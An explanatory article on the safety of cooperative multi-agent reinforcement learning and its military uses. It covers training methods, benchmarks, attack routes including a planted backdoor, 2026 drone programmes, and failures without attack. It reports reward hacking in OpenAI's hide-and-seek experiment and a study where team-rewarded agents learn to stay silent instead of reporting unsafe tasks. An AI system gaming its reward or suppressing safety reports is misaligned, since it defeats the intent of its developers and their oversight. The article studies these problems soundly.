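# Safety of cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning in military and autonomous systems

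## What is a learned team, and how is it trained?

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods for training several agents, by trial and error, to pursue one shared goal. An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a drone, a ground vehicle or a program that guards part of a computer network. A learned team is a group of agents that learned their joint behaviour through such training. For instance, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained teams in simulators of quadrotor swarms, road traffic and power grids for *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Military and autonomous systems are also natural candidates for this training, since their machines often have to act together when radio links are poor and no machine has a full view. Such teams pose safety problems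 that a single machine does not, because members that each work well alone may not work well together, and an adversary who controls or deceives one member may use it to harm the rest.

### From one agent to a team

Reinforcement learning trains an agent with rewards instead of worked examples. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it observes into what it does, so that the sum of rewards over time rises. Later rewards usually count for less: a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives a reward t steps away the weight γᵗ. One large group of methods works by estimating values. Q-learning, the best known of them, keeps a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, an estimate of the total discounted reward that follows if the agent takes a now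 and the best-looking actions afterwards. Each step corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. The agent picks the action with the highest Q. Policy-gradient methods, the other large group, change the policy directly and make an action more likely when it led to a better result than expected.

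In the cooperative case, every agent receives the same reward, so no agent can gain at another's expense. Coordinating their actions is still hard. For example, two defenders might guard a site with a north gate and a south gate. They choose gates at the same moment, without knowing each other's choice, and the team scores 1 if they cover both gates and 0 if they choose the same one. The first defender can take north and the second south, or the other way round. Each plan is a convention, meaning one of several equally good ways to coordinate. Both plans score 1, so the reward gives no reason to prefer either.

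The standard model of such problems is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from these parts:

- I, the set of agents, n in number.
- S, the set of states, where a state is a full description of the situation, together with the probabilities of the possible starting states.
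- Aᵢ, the actions open to agent i. One action from each agent makes a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ).
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a), the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- Ωᵢ, the observations that agent i can receive, and O, the probability of each combination of observations given the joint action and the state it led to.
- H, the number of steps, and γ, the discount factor.

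In the two-gate game, n is 2, each Aᵢ contains north and south, there is one state and one step, and R is 1 for (north, south) and (south, north) and 0 for the other two joint actions. Realistic problems run for many steps, and each agent observes only part of the state. Agent i's policy therefore maps its own history of actions and observations to its next action. Together, the agents' policies form the joint policy, and the goal of training is to find the joint policy with the highest expected discounted reward. Amato notes that a policy that uses only the latest observation can do arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history. Many methods therefore use recurrent networks, which carry information from step to step.

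### Central training, local action

The main obstacle is the size of the search. With k actions per agent, n agents have kⁿ joint actions, so ten drones with five manoeuvres each have 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, at every step. The number of policies grows even faster. If two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, each agent can encounter seven observation histories over three steps. That makes 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies per agent and 16,384 for the pair. With a fourth step, the pair has more than a billion. Finding the best joint policy takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas the same task for one controller with a full view of the state takes polynomial time. Practical methods look for a joint policy that works well, without proof that it is the best.

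A single controller could choose every agent's action, but it would need fast and reliable communication at every step and would have to choose among all kⁿ joint actions. Alternatively, each agent could run Q-learning alone and treat its teammates as part of its surroundings. Those surroundings would then change whenever a teammate learned, so Q-learning would no longer be guaranteed to converge. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) reports that training agents this way for battles in the video game StarCraft II was highly unstable and did not produce a consistently winning team in any of the scenarios tested.

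The most common approach is centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm has access to the true state and every agent's observations and actions. Once trained, each agent's policy uses only that agent's own observations. Deployed agents can therefore act without a radio link, and each chooses among its own k actions instead of the team's kⁿ joint actions. The drawback is that no machine in the field has the full information that guided the training.

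### QMIX

QMIX belongs to the value-based group. Each agent has a network with a memory, which takes in the agent's latest observation and last action and puts out a value Qᵢ for every action open to that agent. During training a further network, the mixer, combines the values of the actions actually taken into one team value Q, subject to a condition:

∂Q/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

The team value never falls when one agent's value rises. Rashid and colleagues enforce this by allowing only non-negative weights in the mixer. Small networks called hypernetworks produce those weights from the true state, so each agent's influence can change with the situation. Training then proceeds as in ordinary Q-learning, with the team in place of the single agent. The algorithm compares the team value Q with the reward received plus the discounted team value of the best next joint action, and adjusts all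 the networks together to shrink the squared difference.

The condition makes the best joint action easier to find. Because a higher individual value never lowers the team value, combining each agent's highest-valued action gives the joint action with the highest team value. For the ten drones, the algorithm compares 50 values instead of nearly ten million. The condition also lets developers discard the mixer after training and have each agent follow its own Qᵢ.

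An older method, value decomposition networks (VDN), adds the individual values. A small test shows the advantage of QMIX's mixer over a sum. One agent first chooses which of two games both agents will play. In the safe game, every joint action gives a reward of 7. In the risky game, the reward is 8 if both agents pick the second action, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. No sum of two individual values can fit all of these rewards. VDN estimated the best outcome of the risky game at about 6.5 and chose the safe game, while QMIX estimated it correctly and received the reward of 8.

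QMIX in turn cannot represent a task in which an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment, such as the two-gate game. Suppose the first defender's network gives north a higher value than south. The condition then requires the team's value for north to be at least as high as for south whatever the second defender does, but if the second defender is at the north gate, the first should go south. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that no method of this kind can represent these payoffs, which they call the "XOR game". QMIX can still win the game. With the usual exploration during training, QMIX and VDN both learned a value close to 1 for one of the two conventions, while their estimates for the other joint actions could be arbitrary. A team can therefore perform perfectly even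 if its estimates are wrong for every joint action outside its convention, but if an accident or an attack pushes it off that convention, it has to rely on its least trustworthy estimates.

### MAPPO

Multi-agent proximal policy optimization, or MAPPO, is a policy-gradient method. It adapts PPO, a standard algorithm for single agents, and Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, showed that it matches or beats more elaborate methods on most of their benchmark tasks. Each agent has an actor, the network that serves as its policy. Training adds a central critic, a network that uses global information to estimate how much reward the team will still collect from the present situation. Call this estimate V. The team plays a batch of episodes with its current policies, and for each step the algorithm compares what happened with what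 the critic had predicted. In the simplest form:

A = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The advantage, A, is positive when the joint action turned out better than predicted, and the algorithm then makes each agent's part in that action more likely. If A is negative, the algorithm makes it less likely. Because one unlucky batch could ruin a good policy, MAPPO limits how much the policy changes. It takes the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximizes the smaller of ρA and the product of A and ρ clipped to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the setting Fu and colleagues used, raising the probability of an action with positive A by more than a fifth does not increase this quantity further. The critic trains on the rewards that followed, and developers discard it after training.

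The advantage is one number for the whole team, so an agent that did something useless still gets credit when its teammates succeed. An earlier method, COMA, addresses this by comparing the outcome with the critic's estimate for other actions the same agent might have taken.

The central critic is popular, but its contribution is less clear. Yu and colleagues also trained a version whose critic receives only local observations, and it did about as well as the central-critic version on most StarCraft maps. The clearest exception was the largest battle between Marines, the game's infantry. In that battle of 27 against 30, the central critic raised the win rate from 69.5% to 93.8%. Amato writes that central and local critics are equivalent in theory under mild assumptions, and that a critic that receives the true state without the agents' histories can harm training when the agents observe only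 part of that state.

### The StarCraft test bed

StarCraft II is the usual test bed for these methods. In Rashid and colleagues' set-up, each agent controls one unit, receives information only from within that unit's sight range, and can move in four directions, stop, or attack an enemy within shooting range. The team's reward is the damage it deals, plus 10 points for each kill and 200 for destroying the whole enemy group, scaled so that an episode yields at most 20. QMIX gained most on maps with mixed unit types. On those maps, VDN did worse than even a hand-written rule, "attack the nearest enemy until it dies". QMIX learned a tactic that nobody had programmed, in which the close-combat units blocked their enemy counterparts while the ranged units fired from a safe distance.

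Yu and colleagues later compared MAPPO and QMIX on 23 maps. On the easy maps, both won nearly every game. On a hard map with 27 Marines against 30, MAPPO won 93.8% of games and QMIX won 39.1%. On another hard map, with six units against eight, MAPPO won 88.3% and QMIX won 9.4%. The opponent is the game's built-in program, which follows hand-written rules and does not adapt to the team. A high win rate is therefore weak evidence of how the team would do against an enemy who studies its habits.

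### Shared networks and the choice of a convention

Developers of both QMIX and MAPPO teams commonly save effort through parameter sharing, in which identical agents run copies of one network trained on the experience of all of them. The agents still act differently because they observe different things, and developers often add an agent's number to its input so that it can take on its own role. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the extended version of the QMIX paper, prescribes adding the number whenever agents share weights.

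Without agent numbers, two defenders that run the same network on the same input each go north with the same probability p. They cover both gates with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds one half, while defenders with separate networks can cover both every time. Fu and colleagues tested agent numbers on a longer version of the problem, in which two agents must cross a narrow bridge in opposite directions and one has to wait. Separate networks reached the best possible score of −0.48, and so did a shared network with agent numbers. Without the numbers, the shared network scored −0.64, and QMIX averaged −1.18. On a StarCraft map with five Marines against six, agent numbers raised the win rate from 35.3% to 89.1%.

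Sharing a network among teammates also has drawbacks for safety. In a study of more than 82,000 experiments, Li and colleagues found that sharing can lower a team's robustness. Robustness is how well the team performs during a disturbance, while resilience is how well it recovers afterwards. Sharing also means that anyone who captures one vehicle and reads out its network has the network of every teammate that shares it.

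With separate policies, the two defenders reliably score 1, but the random starting weights largely decide which of them takes the north gate. Similarly, when four agents must each choose a different one of four actions, 24 of the 256 joint actions succeed, and separately trained policies always settled on only one of the 24. Two training runs can therefore produce teams that score equally well but cannot exchange members. If two defenders who both learned to go north are paired, the south gate stays open. This is a coordination failure, although neither defender is faulty. Fu and colleagues also trained policies that cover all 24 solutions by letting each agent choose after receiving the earlier agents' choices. Such a team needs a working communication channel, which an enemy can attack.

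### Where an adversary can enter

In *SoK*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023) reviewed 57 papers on attacks and defences and sorted the attacks by the part of the system the attacker acts on. An attacker may alter an agent's actions, its observations or the messages between agents. It may also send malicious messages of its own, or only act in the shared environment, creating situations the team handles badly. Two of the three researchers work at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, and ACM Computing Surveys published the survey in 2025 as *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

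Attacks also differ in what the attacker must know. A white-box attacker knows the victim's network weights and can calculate which small change does the most harm. Li and colleagues included white-box attacks on observations in their tests. A black-box attacker has access only to the victim's behaviour. In *Constrained Black-box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) studied an especially restricted attacker, who can collect and perturb the observations of deployed agents but can neither read their weights nor train a substitute. As Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) point out in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developers have white-box access to their own team. They can therefore test it against a better-informed attacker than many it will meet.

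Attacks on messages have become more selective. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) trained a model to generate the most harmful messages, and *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) added methods for choosing which agent and message to attack. The 2023 survey covers only attacks on a running team, but an adversary can also attack before the team is running. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites MARNet, a 2022 attack that plants a backdoor in a cooperative team. A backdoor is behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears.

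The table arranges these routes by the adversary's position. Its last column supposes that the two defenders also have cameras and a radio.

| Way in | What the adversary must control | What it must know | Example with two gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate | The actions of one member, through capture, replacement or interference with its controls | Anything from nothing to the full weights, depending on the attack | One defender goes to the gate that the other already covers |
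| Opponent | Only its own movements in the shared environment | Often just the team's behaviour over many encounters (black-box) | An intruder moves in a way that draws both defenders to one gate |
| Sensors | What one or more members observe | The weights for the most precise attacks; recorded observations for weaker ones | A doctored camera image makes an empty gate look guarded |
| Messages | The radio link, or a member with the right to transmit | The form of the messages and how receivers react to them | A false "north is covered" sends the second defender south, where the first already stands |
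| Training | The simulator, the training data or the network before delivery | How the training works, and the trigger it planted | Both defenders go north whenever a certain marking comes into view |

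## Where are learned teams used in attack and defence, and how much of their behaviour is learned?

The US armed forces now test groups of uncrewed vehicles in the air and on the ground, while researchers train simulated teams for similar tasks. News reports use words such as "swarm", "pack" and "teaming" for three different technical arrangements, only one of which is a learned team.

### Three ways to coordinate a group

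Engineers can write the coordination themselves instead of training the drones to learn it. They may use a script, such as "stay 200 metres behind the leader", or an optimiser, a program that calculates the best division of work as the mission proceeds. Suppose drone A is 1 km from the north gate and 2 km from the south gate, while drone B is 2 km from the north gate and 5 km from the south gate. A script that sends each drone to its nearest gate would send both to the north gate. An optimiser set to cover both gates with the least total travel would send A south and B north, because that totals 4 km, while the reverse totals 6 km.

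In another arrangement, each vehicle has its own learned policy, or learned parts such as a network that recognises obstacles, but written rules or a human commander decide which vehicle goes where. The X-62A, a modified F-16 that learned software has flown in practice dogfights, is a single vehicle of this kind. In a learned team, the members also learn how to divide the work through training, as the QMIX and MAPPO teams did in StarCraft.

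Whether a team's coordination is scripted or learned determines how engineers can correct a fault in it. If a script sends two drones to one gate, an engineer can find the faulty rule and rewrite it. A learned team's plan exists only in the weights of its networks, so the engineer has to find the fault by testing and remove it by further training. A formation can look the same from outside whichever method produced it, so an observer needs to know how the developer built and trained the software to tell which was used. For most military systems, that information is not public.

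### Combat aircraft

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters. Air Force officials intend to have 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032, according to *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026). Shield AI says that several CCAs flew in formation on 26 October 2026 under Hivemind, its software for piloting aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*). *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that this was the first such formation under Hivemind and that the aircraft also carried out tactics against opponents beyond visual range.

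It is undisclosed whether these aircraft were a learned team. In *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026), Shield AI calls its product "mission autonomy software", a label that fits all three arrangements. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* is a little more specific, describing software that makes decisions on board in response to sensor data, mission parameters and the behaviour of other aircraft. In the Oklahoma flight, Hivemind coordinated several aircraft of different types at once. Aircraft in a learned team need to respond to their neighbours, but so do aircraft in a scripted formation, which have to keep their distance from each other.

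In an earlier test, in December 2025, Hivemind flew two BQM-177As, jet-powered target drones of the US Navy, at the Point Mugu Sea Range in California, according to Shield AI (2026). NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation command, says that a simulated F/A-18 fighter led the mission and directed the drones to defend set patrol positions. When simulated enemy aircraft moved towards those positions, the drones responded "according to their mission tasking". The top level of coordination therefore came from the simulated F/A-18. Training may have shaped the drones' responses below that level, but neither organisation identifies the method in its description of the test.

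A human lead had a similar role in October 2026, when an F-22 pilot gave high-level directives to one FQ-44A, a CCA built by Anduril. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, compares the pilot to a quarterback. The flight tested command, and with only one uncrewed aircraft it could not demonstrate a learned team. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, reports that the Air Force also planned to include CCAs in a large exercise, Emerald Flag, to test how they work with crewed aircraft. If any of those drones learned to coordinate in a simulator, they would have to cooperate with human pilots whose habits the training may not have covered.

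Developers can also change an aircraft's software without changing the aircraft. In a flight announced in February 2026, a YFQ-44A, the prototype of the same aircraft, switched in mid-air between Hivemind and Anduril's own program, Lattice, and completed test tasks with both. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs During Single Flight* (2026) presents this as a sign of technical maturity. The Air Force gains a choice of suppliers, but could also end up with aircraft running different software in one formation. If each program had learned its own convention, two aircraft that perform well in their original teams could clash, like the two defenders who both learned to go north, and a test with one aircraft cannot reveal that problem.

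The Air Force Research Laboratory and Air Combat Command flew another uncrewed aircraft, the XQ-67A, at the Nevada Test and Training Range to test autonomous teaming (Singsit, 2026, *AFRL, ACC fly XQ-67A drone to test autonomous teaming*). The source of its coordination is also undisclosed. "Teaming" describes the purpose of the flight, and an aircraft can practise it under a script, an optimiser or a policy trained alone.

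### Ground vehicles and armed drones

The public knows more about the four ground vehicles that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tested at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026. An operator received satellite images of a simulated threat and sent the group to investigate, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (商傳媒, 2026). One vehicle drove up a hill while the other three waited (Campbell and Slayton, *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*, 2026). Halfway up, it detected a possible target and stopped. Two others moved forward in support, and a simulated rocket then hit a target about 300 yards away.

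The vehicles moved and detected targets by themselves, but a human operator decided whether to attack. Jason Gregory of DARPA told reporters that the vehicles would not fire before a human gave the order. The Fort Knox group therefore did not operate as an "autonomous weapon system", which DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated.

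The vehicles came from RACER, a programme for off-road driving that began in 2021. In *RACER's finish line* (2026), DARPA describes the programme's product as a collection of algorithms, datasets and neural networks that can run on any ground vehicle with suitable sensors. The software predicts terrain that the sensors cannot yet detect, such as a road continuing beyond the crest of a hill, and the vehicle drives more cautiously when the prediction is uncertain. Developers can retrain a model for unfamiliar terrain in about a day, compared with weeks for earlier systems. Fast retraining is useful to soldiers, but each retraining produces a somewhat different network, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

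All of that learning concerns how one vehicle perceives the ground and drives over it. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes DARPA's statement that the four vehicles "worked as a team". When the lead vehicle finds a target, it stops and two others advance, but a short script could produce the same sequence. The public evidence does not reveal the method that coordinates the vehicles. DARPA planned further tests for December 2026 to collect soldiers' opinions of the system.

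It is hard to tell whether even the individual vehicles in the US Army's trial in Germany used learned behaviour. The Army held the live-fire trial to compare options for its future formations, and combined coordinated drone strikes, uncrewed ground vehicles and existing missile systems (Singsit, 2026, *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*). Soldiers can coordinate strikes by radio and a timetable, without any learned component, so the fact that the strikes were coordinated does not show whether the drones had trained together.

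### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The US military is also building an organisation to buy and use such systems on a much larger scale. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic equipment across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a four-star officer will lead it and that it will have some of the powers of an armed service. Hegseth drew on the war in Ukraine, which in his view showed the value of adapting quickly rather than of any one type of drone.

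A temporary group, Project Agincourt, is preparing the command. Its leaders are Owen West, on leave as director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. A memo that they issued on 30 November sets these target dates, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

- 4 December 2026: send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on careers in robotics.
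- 31 December 2026: confer with Congress about the command's proposed powers, including powers to buy equipment.
- 7 January 2027: nominate the first permanent commander.
- 1 October 2027: reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can begin its work.

A new combatant command needs legislation. If Congress does not pass it, West and Strasiser wrote, the secretary can delegate powers that already exist.

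The plan covers uncrewed equipment in general and does not depend on learned teams, but its emphasis on fast adaptation would affect them. Project Agincourt is meant to link soldiers with companies in short cycles of use and improvement, and each cycle could mean retraining a learned team. Separately trained teams may be unable to exchange members, so each new version would need its own tests, including tests alongside older versions still in use. None of the milestones Vincent reports is a technical test or a safety standard.

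### Teams trained for combat and interception

Researchers publish much more about their training methods than military developers do, so the researchers' systems are easier to classify. *Dogfight Simulation of Autonomous Swarm UAVs Based on Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Comertler, Bora and Cetin, describes drones trained for air combat in a simulator that models flight and weapons. The drones learned through PPO, the policy-gradient method that MAPPO builds on, and each acted on its own once trained. Their reward combined terms for cooperation, such as engaging a target together, with terms for safety, such as avoiding collisions. This is a learned team. It won 85% of its fights against a hand-written opponent, but none of the drones flew outside the simulator.

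The win rate is limited evidence of the team's ability because its opponents used hand-written tactics, which Comertler and colleagues themselves argue often cope badly with unpredictable opponents. The collision terms only penalise collisions during training, so they offer less protection than a fixed limit would. The policy can still use a manoeuvre that risks a collision if it wins enough fights.

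In defence against drones, the defenders must decide which attackers to stop first. Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, simulated 50 drones attacking three zones of different value, which were defended by four fixed weapons. Each weapon needed time to turn towards a target and half a second to recharge. The learned policy received noisy estimates of the drones' positions and explosive power, along with the state of the weapons. It then chose one target for each weapon, from 50⁴ (6.25 million) possible combinations.

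One network made all four choices, so this system is a single learned controller rather than a learned team. No weapon has its own policy, which avoids the problem of mismatched conventions, but the controller needs a working connection to every weapon. Palmas trained it with PPO for 80 million simulated steps. The reward was zero unless a drone struck a protected zone, which brought a penalty equal to the drone's explosive power multiplied by the zone's value. The training also excluded drones that the weapons had already destroyed or that had hit the ground, and this change alone made learning about ten times faster.

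Palmas compared the policy with a hand-written rule over 500 simulated attacks:

| Average over 500 attacks | Hand-written rule | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the zones | 52.1% | 40.7% |
| Time weapons spent locked on a target | 53.3% | 66.8% |
| Use of the weapons | 55.0% | 63.3% |

The learned controller reduced damage by about 22% relative to the rule, but its advantage may not come from learning alone. The rule scores each drone by its explosive power and its distance from the zones, weighted by the zones' value and size. The score ignores the drone's speed and heading, and the direction each weapon points. The learned controller receives the weapons' angles and the drones' earlier positions, from which it can infer their movement. A better rule with the same information might reduce the difference. The attackers also followed routes fixed in advance, so the experiment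 does not measure how well the defence works against a swarm that reacts to it.

Palmas intends the controller to advise human operators, who would approve or change its recommendations, but the simulated attack would leave them little time. The fastest drones fly at 30 metres per second and start about 130 metres from the centre of the nearest zone, so they can reach it in under five seconds. An operator could hardly review separate recommendations for 50 drones in that time, and might have to approve a general plan beforehand. The study used no physical weapons or drones, and Palmas lists cooperation among several learned defenders as future work.

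A research group at the University of Luxembourg (2025) trains drone swarms to intercept intruders and escort them away from sensitive airspace. Early in training, the drones tend to bunch together and leave gaps, which earns a low score. After millions of simulated runs, they learn to spread out and stay out of one another's way. The group then tries the behaviour on small physical drones in an indoor laboratory. These swarms are learned teams, but the university's announcement gives no team size, baseline or success rate.

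The Luxembourg researchers also changed the reward. A surveillance drone may need to cover a large area, save its battery and stay in contact with the swarm. The usual Dec-POMDP reward combines these goals into one weighted sum, and the weights set how much battery the drone should use for extra coverage. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate number for each goal, so developers can compare how different policies balance them, including how they trade safety against mission performance, before choosing one. The group also wants drones to keep learning during missions. That could help them adapt to a new threat, but the team in the air would then differ from the one its developers tested.

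### Teams that defend networks

Members of a learned team need not be vehicles. Zhou and colleagues (2025), whose work Palmas summarises, trained agents to protect a drone swarm's communications from denial-of-service attacks, which try to block a network by overloading or jamming it. The agents respond by changing radio frequency and by passing the role of leader from one drone to another. Both responses require agreement across the swarm; if only half the drones changed frequency, for example, the defence would split the network.

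The CAGE challenges provide a public test bed for such defenders. Defence researchers from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States set up these competitions, in which software agents protect a simulated network from an intruder. The early challenges used a single defender. The third placed a defender on each of 18 simulated drones that relayed messages for one another, and the fourth divided a military network among five defenders. A defender in the fourth challenge can restore an infected machine or block traffic from another part of the network, but either action may interrupt legitimate work. Entrants may submit hand-written defenders as well as trained ones, so an entry is a learned team only if its defenders trained together.

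### Civilian uses

Civilian researchers apply the same methods to road traffic and power grids, and some of Li and colleagues' experiments use these settings. Drone research includes surveillance of the ground and surveys of fields, though the two examples Palmas cites use central controllers. DARPA expects companies to adapt the RACER software for farming, construction, mining and transport. In those uses too, individual vehicles would have learned parts but would not form a learned team.

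### What is public about fielded learned teams

None of the military systems tested in 2026 is publicly identified as a learned team. The learned parts that developers have described, such as RACER's perception, belong to individual vehicles. Vincent writes that drone swarms have appeared in the Middle East and in the war between Russia and Ukraine, but this does not show that the drones learned to work as a team, because an attacker can create a swarm by launching many drones at once on preset routes. The clearest physical examples of learned teams come from research, including the indoor flights in Luxembourg and real quadrotors that use pursuit and evasion behaviour learned in simulation.

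This is weak evidence that armed forces have no such teams. Companies and armed forces both have reasons to keep their training methods private, so a learned team could already be among the systems whose coordination is undisclosed. To classify one of these systems, an outsider would need to know whether its members trained together on a shared reward, which decisions still follow written rules or come from a human lead, and whether the networks change after deployment. To judge its safety, they would also need results against opponents that adapt and with a member missing or captured. Without that information, experiments on simulated teams can identify weaknesses that a military team might have, but they cannot establish that a particular fielded system has them.

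## How does a learned team fail when nobody attacks it?

A learned team can cause harm or fail at its task even when every machine works as built and nobody attacks it. The training reward may have left out something important, such as the safety of bystanders. The agents may have settled on a poor plan because the better one scored badly during training whenever a partner made a mistake. They may also have to work with new partners that learned different conventions.

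### Rewards that leave something out

Training improves only what the reward measures. If a search team's reward counts only the targets it finds, flying low over a crowd does not reduce the reward, and training favours that route whenever it is even slightly faster. This is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the reward itself from bugs or missing rules in the training environment. Developers correct a flawed reward by changing what it measures and a flawed environment by repairing the simulator, although many cases involve both problems.

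The best-known example with teams is OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated area with movable boxes and ramps. Each hider received +1 when all hiders were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. No reward depended on the boxes or ramps, but the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers then learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps far away.

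The researchers expected the contest to end there. But after 380 million total episodes, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter. The simulator let agents move themselves even when they weren't standing on the ground, so an agent on top of a box could grip it and move it across the floor.

Box surfing exploited the environment, but another trick exploited a gap in the reward. According to Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's findings, hiders that weren't penalised for leaving the play area would occasionally take a box and run with it endlessly. Baker and colleagues used a penalty of 10 for agents that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square. This penalty closes one gap, which the researchers could see because they watched the agents play. OpenAI writes in its post on the experiment that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment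 or its physics.

These were simple agents in a game, but the timing of their behaviour matters for real systems. Box surfing appeared only after hundreds of millions of episodes of apparently settled play, so good behaviour at one stage of training is weak evidence of how a team will behave after more training. Military rewards can have similar gaps. Palmas's drone-defence controller, for example, lost no reward for wreckage that fell outside the protected zones.

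Adding terms to the reward can create new problems. Suppose developers pay a drone for every metre it moves towards its gate. It can earn more by flying back and forth than by guarding the gate. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) cites a classic remedy by Ng and colleagues, which gives each state s a potential Φ(s), such as minus the distance to the gate, and adds this to the reward:

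γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In that case, a drone that retreats loses the reward it gained by approaching, and the best policies are the same as under the original reward. Anything the original reward omits is still missing. The 2026 work instead measures the incentives that a proposed reward creates and uses the measurements to repair the reward.

### Why a team settles for a poor plan

Even a reward that includes everything important can lead to a poor plan. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a small example in which two agents each choose A, B or C. The team receives 3 if both choose A, −6 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. Let p be the probability that the partner chooses A. The average rewards are then:

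- for A, 3p − 6(1 − p)
- for B or C, −6p

A is better only if the partner chooses it more than 2/5 of the time. At the start of training, the agents try all three actions equally often, so each chooses A only 1/3 of the time. A then averages −3 and the alternatives average −2. Each agent therefore chooses A less often, which lowers A's average further for the other. They end up with 0, although they could have got 3 by both choosing A. This is called relative overgeneralisation. The agents judge an action by its average result with a partner who acts arbitrarily, so they miss its value with a partner who cooperates.

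The outcome depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty for a failed attempt were 1 instead of 6, the threshold would be 1/5, and agents exploring at random would move towards A. A developer who raises the penalty after collisions may therefore teach a team to avoid every manoeuvre in which vehicles pass close together, including those it could have learned to do safely.

The standard test for this problem is the Climb Game, which dates from 1998 and is still in use. The table shows the payoffs from *QSIM* (2026), with the first agent's actions relabelled so that the best outcome is (A, A).

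| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Against a random partner, agent 1's average reward is −6.3 for A, −7.7 for B and 3.7 for C. C is also best for agent 2, so the pair first moves to (C, C), where the reward is 5. Agent 2 then learns that switching to B raises the reward to 6, and agent 1 
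also switches to B, which raises it to 7. They stop at (B, B) because the reward would be −30 if either agent tried A alone. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the same progression.

A central critic can learn that (A, A) is worth 11, but *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that such a critic does not make cooperation easier to learn, because the individual actors cannot use that information effectively. Optimistic methods do better by giving less weight to disappointing results, on the assumption that the partner was still experimenting. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), an optimistic version of MAPPO reached the best joint action, while the ordinary version converged on a poorer one. The assumption is riskier outside a game. If a gust of wind, rather than a partner's experiment,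 caused the −30, an optimistic agent would learn to underrate a real danger.

A team can have both a gap in its reward and a poor joint plan. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (2026) considers agents that are rewarded as a team for completed tasks, whether or not those tasks are safe. If an agent's report stops an unsafe task, the whole team loses the reward. When all agents share one policy, training can lead them to stay silent even if they would earn the most by all reporting. Once agents report, extra witnesses give an unsafe task more chances to be stopped, but they also make it harder for training to move silent agents towards reporting. Adding vehicles to watch one another is therefore no substitute for a reward that makes reporting worthwhile.

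### Partners who learned different conventions

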